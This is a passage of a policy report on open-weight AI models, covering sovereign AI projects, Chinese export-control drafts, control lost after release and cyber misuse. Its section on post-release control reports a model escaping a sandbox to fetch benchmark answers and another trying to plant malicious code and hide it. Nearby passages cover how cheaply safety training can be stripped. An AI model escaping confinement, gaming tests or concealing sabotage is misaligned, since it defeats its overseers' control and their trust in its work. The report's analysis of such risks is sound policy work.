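Changing a model takes more computing power than running it. In full fine-tuning, the computer stores each weight along with the correction it is about to make and a running record of earlier corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for K3 would be about 45 terabytes, more than twice the combined memory of 64 B300s. A less demanding technique called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, but the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory.

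Free software has made the engineering easier. Programs for running K3 and training it further were ready on the day the weights came out, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). But a team still has to know how the particular model works. K3 writes out its reasoning before each answer and needs that reasoning included with the next question. Many standard programs discard it. Moonshot warns that the quality of K3's answers can then become very unstable, which might lead a team that didn't know the cause to conclude that the model was bad.

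Adaptation also needs local data, such as text in the national language, and people who can judge the results. Moonshot has not disclosed what it trained K3 on (NVIDIA, 2026), so engineers who want to improve the model's Khmer can't look up how much Khmer the training data included. They have to test the model, collect text and find out by trial what helps.

Some obstacles have little to do with AI. Dennis and colleagues point out that many countries lack broadband, affordable devices, digital skills or steady electricity. A national data centre doesn't help a clinic without an internet connection. Chatham House considers cheap, reliable energy critical for countries that want to run their own AI, which gives energy-rich states an advantage.

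### What other countries have built

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's authors, reports that in January 2026 the index listed 139 projects, including 50 language models, in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026.

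In the January data, 40 of these countries' 50 language-model projects had disclosed their method. Of those 40, 19 built on open weights, 17 trained a model from scratch and 4 did both. Across the 23 projects that used open weights, Meta's Llama appeared 14 times, the French company Mistral's models 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times and Alibaba's Qwen 5 times. Most of the 50 projects also publish their own weights or plan to, so other countries can build on the adapted models.

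Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has versions based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the region's mixing of American and Chinese models as a deliberate hedge against depending on either country. Developers who switch base models can reuse their regional text and tests, but they have to repeat the fine-tuning, because adjustments made to Llama's weights don't fit Qwen's.

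Published weights let the United Arab Emirates use a Chinese model without giving up American hardware. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Months earlier, the country had announced Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project with American companies.

The index counts projects and does not measure how much better the adapted models handle local languages than the models they started from. CNAS does report one concrete result. Apertus, a public Swiss model trained from scratch, performs well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and it now does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

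Training from scratch costs much more. A consortium led by SK Telecom built South Korea's 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, with government support. Pre-training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the project list in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. At November's median rent of $4.61 per chip per hour, the computing would cost between $8 million and $12 million, not counting failed experiments, data or salaries. Most national models trained from scratch are far smaller, and CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier.

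Governments have focused mostly on hardware. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects in the current index, models 32% and data 9%. Only one government in five backs a project to collect or share data, although a country's own language data and records are the resources foreign developers are least likely to supply.

Spending is also uneven. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. By contrast, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that it hopes will serve 300 researchers at five or more African institutions within three years. The grant would not cover a year's on-demand rent for the 64 B300s in the table above.

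Announced projects don't always become working systems. The Stanford FSI memo says that many lack clear funding and technical expertise. The index shows that governments want control over AI and often pursue it through open weights, but it is weaker evidence that citizens already benefit.

### Dependence on chips and cloud services

Most of these projects still rely on American technology. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the projects CNAS examined name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a data centre to avoid American cloud companies still depends on American technology, but at a different layer.

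In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that would run DeepSeek's model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Sharma recounts that the government retracted the announcement within a day, amid pressure from the United States. The United States could not take back DeepSeek's weights, which anyone in Malaysia could still download, but it influenced which chips the government was willing to run them on.

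Access to American chips was uncertain too. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on unpublished model weights also capped how many advanced chips much of the world could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. In November 2026 the United States again began requiring licences for advanced chips going to several countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia. A ministry planning a data centre over those two years would have faced three sets of chip rules, even though the weights it had downloaded stayed the same.

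A country's access to chips can be revoked less completely than its access to a hosted model. An export rule can stop future shipments, but it does not switch off machines the country already owns. A government that bought eight B300s and stored K3 on them could keep using both as long as the hardware lasted and the government had power and spare parts.

The chips a country already owns become less useful as models change. Nvidia lists only its newest generation, Blackwell, as supported hardware for K3. Hyperstack got the model running on the older H100, but it ran slowly and needed four times as many chips as a B300 machine does. A country that could no longer buy new chips could still run its old models at full speed, but it might struggle to run new ones, even if their weights were free.

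Sharma warns that China could use free models to sell the products and services that go with them. She compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network, which the Chinese company ZTE began to build in 2006 with $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it later had to bring in Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Huawei now offers cloud services in Egypt and has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. DeepSeek has released a model in a number format it designed for the next generation of Chinese chips.

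The comparison is weaker for the models themselves, as Sharma acknowledges. Ethiopia couldn't copy a telephone exchange, whereas a ministry can keep its current model and retrain on an American one within months. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. The dependence would become harder to escape if a country's engineers, software and data centres all became specialised for one supplier.

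CNAS (2026) argues, citing the UAE, that keeping AI services within one country can make them much less resilient in a crisis, and that American companies can offer continuity that local providers usually can't. This is a good argument against relying on a single domestic data centre, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears being cut off by an order from Washington. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 even though the American service they used had plenty of data centres. Such a government could keep a copy of the weights and rent computers in more than one country, so that no single provider could cut it off.

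## How the benefit ages, and what happens if the next model is withheld

A government that builds on downloaded weights usually counts on both the model it has and better models it expects to download later. Only its access to the model it already has is irrevocable. A developer that has published the weights of five models can withhold its sixth, and nobody abroad has a claim to it.

### How far a model falls behind

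Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best closed models when Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026. If a country downloads a model with that lag, nobody publishes a better one for a year, and closed models keep improving at the same pace, the country will then be 15 months behind. By Epoch AI's estimate, that gap is nearly four times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Users who never update can fall behind even while releases continue. A ministry still running DeepSeek-R1 in December 2026 is about 27 months behind, because the model was already about four months behind when it came out in January 2025.

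A released model can still do the same tasks equally well after someone else has a better one. The canton of Ticino's fine-tuned model, for example, will translate the same kinds of documents as well as it does now. The same goes for models that sort letters, answer routine questions about benefits or recognise a diseased cassava leaf. Some of a model's knowledge, such as tax law, will go out of date, but staff can include the new rules in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

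Companies that compete with users of newer models are worse off. A software company in Nairobi may write code as well as it did a year ago and still lose customers to a rival whose newer model does the work faster.

In cyber defence, a user who keeps an old model can become less safe over time. A bank's model will still find the kinds of flaws it always has, but attackers with a newer model may find flaws it misses. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, says that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos have made Beijing worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and have led Chinese companies to work on their own versions.

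Users can slow this ageing by improving the model themselves. Fine-tuning, for example, can make an old model much better at a particular job. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that people have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. But few of these developers have enough chips to pre-train a successor.

### The comparison with telephone networks

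Sharma argues that countries become dependent on Chinese AI because of the next release rather than the weights they already hold. She compares this with Huawei, the Chinese company that became the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. Chinese state banks lent Huawei's customers money on terms that no profit-seeking company could match, as a Samsung executive told British lawmakers. The US government feared that China would use the equipment to spy, but there is no publicly confirmed case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor. In Sharma's view, China's power came from being the supplier that customers had to go back to.

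Leaving such a supplier can be expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, so Congress provided another $3 billion. The work is still unfinished after six years.

Ethiopia's experience with ZTE is closer to that of a country adopting free weights. It accepted Chinese credit partly because it did not have to liberalise its economy in return, but it awarded huge contracts without competition and took on more than a decade of repayments. Sharma warns that Chinese AI may similarly come with "no strings attached" only in its early years.

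The comparison with a telephone network is limited because a network needs spare parts and extensions, often from the company that built it, while a downloaded model needs nothing more from its developer. If the developer stops releasing weights, it withholds an improvement but doesn't put an existing service at risk.

Switching between American and Chinese models is also still easy, as Sharma accepts, and the Southeast Asian projects that mix the two can continue with either. Raschka's figures suggest that if every Chinese lab had stopped publishing weights on 3 December 2026, a country that moved from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would have lost about 12 weeks of general progress. After that, its position would have depended on American releases.

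The hedge therefore works only while someone else keeps publishing good models. It would fail if American and Chinese developers stopped around the same time, which could happen if their models became too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

Switching to other models could also become harder. Sharma would start to worry if fine-tuned models, software tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese models faster than users could move them. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. The 100,000 Qwen derivatives show how widely people use Qwen but are weak evidence of how hard it would be to leave, because many may be small experiments or easy to rebuild.

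Given this uncertainty, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advises companies that use Chinese models to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that every future release will come with downloadable weights.

### Why developers publish weights, and when they might stop

Developers have several commercial reasons to give weights away. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Moonshot sells hosted access to the same models it publishes, and Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's API revenue tripled after it released K3.

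Reputation also gives companies a reason to release weights, especially companies that foreigners distrust. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to be open to enter their market. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote this explanation and add that Chinese labs are also short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A lab without enough chips to serve every customer can still gain users by letting them run its model on their own hardware.

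#### A model of the commercial choice

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the release decision as a game between two companies. A developer starts with a general model of performance α₀ and chooses its openness, ω, between 0 and 1. A specialist then improves the model to performance α₁ for a particular field, such as medicine. The improved model brings in revenue equal to α₁.

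With a closed model, the developer gets a share δ of that revenue and pays a hosting cost of c for each unit of performance. With a fully open model, the specialist keeps the revenue and pays for hosting, while the developer gains only reputation, worth ε for each unit of performance. Openness also makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve the model, but it costs the developer α₀ω to document the release and manage its risks. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is:

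(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω)

The specialist improves the model until further work would cost more than it earns, which gives:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

A specialist with an almost closed model can hardly improve it, so α₁ stays close to α₀ and the developer earns about (δ − c)α₀. If the model is fully open, α₁ rises to α₀ + (1 − c)/2, and the developer earns ε times that amount minus α₀. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.5 and c is 0.1, the payoffs are:

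| Initial performance, α₀ | Payoff if fully open | Payoff if almost closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.275 | 0.40 |

The developer of a weak model benefits more from opening it, because the specialist's improvements add to the developer's reputation. A strong model can earn more if it stays closed, since customers will pay for it as it is. Qiu and colleagues find the same general tendency when they allow partial openness and let the companies bargain over δ. They cite Google, which releases its weaker models and keeps its stronger ones closed.

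This suggests that developers might stop publishing weights once their models are good enough to sell without outside help. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that better models cost more to release. If release cost nothing, the developer in this example would do better to open the model at every level of performance. The game also has only one developer, so it leaves out competition between labs. Both companies face the same hosting cost, which excludes the chip shortage that makes release attractive to Chinese labs.

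Moonshot's behaviour only partly fits the theory. It published K3 even though the model was close to the frontier. But the licence's hosting clause makes K3 only partly open in the game's terms, and Moonshot can still collect some of the revenue.

Other Chinese companies have been less willing to publish their weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue.

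#### Why the Chinese government has supported release

The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep weights public. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run open-weight models offline on secret data, with no provider able to cut them off. Public weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their hardware to models that people already use.

Open models support Chinese diplomacy as well. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries get access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that receive open models will also come to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. China would lose some of this influence if it stopped publishing weights, so the government has a reason to keep the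 releases going even if a company would rather stop.

### China's proposed export controls

In May 2026, Chinese legal scholars discussed limits on open models at a round table convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file a notice before publishing basic technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally withhold core technology that affects national security, or publish it only in a limited way.

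Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws in software. A senior engineer at Zhipu saw less danger. He told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China, and that the United States already has stronger ones.

#### The consultations of July 2026

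Reuters reported in early July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of China's best models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the proposals would still have let foreigners use the models online, but they would have relied on a service that China could cut off instead of weights they could keep. Officials also considered limits on sending training data abroad. Companies warned that the controls could slow innovation and make it harder for them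 to compete internationally.

#### The draft of 16 October 2026

China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a milder proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's existing export-control catalogue. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list of others, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

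A large model would go on the restricted list if it met any one of several conditions, which Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, sets out:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.
- Its developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data".

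Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the draft's parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the limit, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten. Because the ranking changes as better models are released, the draft would probably cover most of the Chinese models that foreign developers will want next.

The draft treats different kinds of foreign access differently. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, report the commerce ministry's explanation:

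| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model to foreigners through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Has already published the technology as open source or in a paper | Outside the controls |
| Publishes a restricted model as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
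| Installs a restricted model on other computers abroad | Needs a licence |

According to the ministry, companies with an automatic licence could generally export as soon as they reported the export. Weights already online would stay legal to share because public technology is exempt. A company would still have to notify the government before publishing a new restricted model, so officials would learn of the release in time to stop it.

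China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. These controls could affect foreign governments that want AI for cyber defence, for whom a newer model matters more than it does for a translation office.

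Another concern was that Chinese AI companies might come under foreign ownership. Manus, which had developed a well-known AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong sees the case as an important influence on the draft. The draft would cover transfers of ownership and intellectual property, as well as overseas installations of unpublished models.

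#### What has happened since the draft

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on 16 October, before any final rules were issued. Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models as open source and licensed them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, notes that neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public around the same time, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

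The Yuyuan Tantian post also quotes lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft. They say the ministries adjusted the technical criteria and took up many of the concerns companies had raised. The companies still want clearer instructions on how to apply the rules.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and as of early December the ministries had not published a final list. The releases since October suggest that Chinese developers are still releasing weights. They are weaker evidence that this will continue, because the government could remove the automatic licence in a later revision. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

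### What training data, code and know-how would add

A country that could train its own successor models would depend less on what others choose to publish. To do that, it would need the skills used to train the released model, along with training data and code, which developers seldom share, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

Engineers who had the training data and found a model's Khmer too weak could add Khmer text and train the next model on the improved collection. The data would also save them much of the work of gathering and cleaning text. The code would let them repeat the training on a small scale, see how each step affects the result and change the method.

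Some knowledge is in neither the data nor the code. For instance, engineers learn from failed training runs which settings make a large model unstable. A developer can share some of this in a detailed paper, but joint projects and training for foreign engineers would probably teach more.

Even with all this, frontier training would remain too expensive for most countries. An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At November's median rent of $4.61 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $320 million. South Korea's A.X K1 took far less computing, but national models like it lag well behind the frontier.

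Published data and code also age, because developers keep finding better methods. A team that has trained one model can experiment and adopt some of these methods itself, but a country that has only weights must wait for someone else's next release. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization may get some help with this, because China's October draft promises them easier exports of the technology they need for joint training programmes and technology sharing.

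## What developers and governments can no longer control after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, or see who is using them or for what. A foreign government with a copy therefore doesn't have to worry that the developer will cut off its access, and neither does a criminal group.

### What a host can do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a company has over a model it hosts and argue that it loses all of them over a copy someone else has downloaded.

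| Power | With a hosted model | With a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can screen requests and spot patterns of abuse | Only the person running the copy can keep logs |
| Rate limits | The provider can cap how much anyone uses the model | The user's chips set the only limit |
| Account bans | The provider can shut out a user | The user has no account with the developer |
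| Safeguard updates | The provider can change the safeguards for everyone at once | Each holder decides whether to install an update, and the old version keeps working |
| Investigation | The provider can trace harmful requests to an account | The developer has no record of the requests |
| Shutdown | The provider can withdraw the model | The developer can close only its own service |

Some of these powers pass to other companies. Commercial hosts of open-weight models can monitor their own customers and ban them. Tse and colleagues call such platforms the main remaining means of control. But a banned customer can move to another host, or rent chips and run the model privately. Hugging Face can also delete a dangerous version from its site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes such deletions as a significant barrier for casual users that won't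 stop a motivated one.

Developers can try to mark a model so that investigators can recognise its output or trace modified versions back to the original. People who hold the weights can remove these marks with some effort, so marking helps most against careless users.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the recipient gains a model nobody else can change or retire. But the recipient also has to do the maintenance a host would otherwise do. If researchers find a flaw in the model, a ministry that uses it has to hear about the flaw and fix its own copy. When many products share one base model, an unfixed flaw can make all of them fail in the same way.

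Models can also cause trouble without a malicious user. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes worse behavior by a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which in a test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then conceal the attempt. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how often models misbehave, but only a closed model's host can correct the model for every user.

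### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. This training comes with the weights, unlike a host's filters and monitoring, but users can undo it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Most people wouldn't have to do this themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards.

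Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A ministry that fine-tunes a model for Khmer would need to test its safety again.

Some open-weight models refuse very little even before anyone modifies them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from attacking simulated networks.

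Safeguards on closed models fail too. Researchers have removed one closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service. Unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, however, the provider can detect and end such abuse.

Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and modify. But these requirements offer limited protection. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else, and a machine large enough to hold Kimi K3 rents for about $75 an hour, which an organised criminal group can afford.

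### How good open models are at hacking

Most of the recent evidence on dangerous abilities concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

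AISI cautioned that these results did not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. Later tests suggest that open models had not yet matched them. In one of the simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. These simulations have no defenders to notice and respond to the intruder, so a real, well-protected company would be harder to attack.

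Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of 16 October 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI found a shorter lag of four months for general ability, so a developer can publish a model that is close to the frontier overall but further behind the best closed models at hacking.

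A model can still be dangerous when it is half a year behind the frontier. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users and work out which flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies have long relied on this work taking attackers time and expertise.

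Price also matters, because attackers can make many attempts. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

### Evidence of harm

Reports of attacks lagged behind these test results for most of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not observed such a rise, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

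Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the attacks' lower cost and greater speed largely to freely available hacking frameworks. Security teams had built these frameworks to test their own defences, and attackers were combining them with cheap, capable open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

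This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 without creating new kinds of attack. The NCSC also expected most criminal groups to repurpose existing commercial and open-source models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that better open-weight models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services.

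The NCSC's finding is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but weaker evidence of how much harm the models add. The agency grouped open models with illegally resold access to closed ones, so its statement does not show how many attacks depended on published weights. Some attackers would presumably have used closed models or older open ones if the newest weights had stayed private.

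The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is thinner. *AI openness*, an article from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this risk possible but uncertain. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked an open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The anecdote confirms that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that a novice could have followed the answer.

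#### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same weights. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A bank can also run such a model on its own machines without showing its code to a foreign company. Horne credited AI with helping companies find and fix security flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

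A patch protects only people who install it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, and he expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. A hospital can't let an AI agent rewrite its systems overnight without risking patient care, while an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. Open weights may therefore help well-staffed defenders a good deal but leave slower organisations worse off.

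### Why uncertainty favours waiting

Testers can't find everything a model can do before release, because people keep inventing new ways to use it and some models now recognise when they are being tested. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, a developer that hosts the model can block it, but one that has published the weights can only warn people. This difference is the main argument for setting a stricter standard for publishing weights than for hosting.

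A made-up example shows when the argument works. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability the testers missed. The ability would cause 100 units of harm if the weights were public, but only 10 if the model were hosted, because the host would eventually notice and block it. Publishing the weights brings one more unit of benefit per month than hosting. If the ability exists, three months of hosted use would have an 80% chance of revealing it in time to remove it before publication.

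| | Publish now | Host for three months, then publish |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm while hosted | 0 | 10% × 10 = 1 |
| Expected harm from public weights | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 20% × 100 = 2 |
| Benefit lost by waiting | 0 | 3 |
| Total cost | 10 | 6 |

Waiting is better in this example. But if the chance of a hidden danger were only 2%, the expected loss would be 2 units from publishing now and 3.6 from waiting, so the developer should publish. Waiting would also be pointless if the developer learned nothing from hosted use. The argument therefore supports delaying the release of models that might be very dangerous and that the developer can learn more about, but not keeping every model closed indefinitely.

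The benefit lost by waiting depends on the recipient. A company that trusts its American provider loses little by using the hosted version for three months, but a government that remembers the order of June 2026 may value having its own copy much more.

Delaying the release of weights also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If a leading lab released the weights of its best model on launch day, defenders would not have that window.

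Tse and colleagues similarly recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a skilled, well-funded user could get out of it, whereas developers can reasonably judge a hosted model by the version customers receive.

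### What one more release adds

A developer can argue that keeping its model private would achieve little if attackers can already download a similar one. This argument depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic found that an open-weight Kimi model could produce the same exploit code that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. Lawfare noted in July that freely available models were already extremely useful for various offensive tasks.

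According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot justified releasing the model partly by pointing to stronger closed models that had been public for at least three months. But attackers who use a closed model face monitoring and may lose their accounts, so a comparison with other downloadable models is more informative. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also an open model, solved 85.7%. This result supports Moonshot's decision better than the comparison with closed models does.

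The argument weakens as a release nears the frontier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. If a leading lab released the weights of one of those models, attackers would gain an ability that no other download could give them. In the simulated network attack, they would go from a model that gets about halfway to one that nearly finishes. The gap may have grown since those tests. On 1 December 2026, Britain's NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

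Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of ten releases made successful attacks 5% more common, attacks would rise by 63% in total, though every developer could say that its own model had changed little. The OECD article compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, because each release becomes the baseline for judging the next. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning. A developer can avoid this shifting baseline by also comparing its model with those available a year or two earlier.

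Moonshot says it aims not to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability with open weights. This is a real limit, but it rises whenever an American lab releases a stronger closed model, and Moonshot can then publish a stronger open model without exceeding it.

### Testing a model at its worst

A developer can test before release what attackers might do with a model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing. Its researchers then fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and compared the results with existing open and closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI found the modified versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and it published the weights that August.

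This kind of test answers an important objection from Toh and Jain, who argue that ordinary safety evaluations of the original model reveal little about the versions other people will make from it. OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards and tested some of those versions itself, so the hundreds of copies without safeguards that later appeared do not refute its conclusion.

The test was still limited to methods OpenAI knew in 2025, and later users may have better data or combine the model with new tools. OpenAI also set its own thresholds and made the decision without outside oversight, which Özcan and colleagues criticize. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and testing by one developer does little good if its competitors don't do the same.

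### Removing dangerous training data

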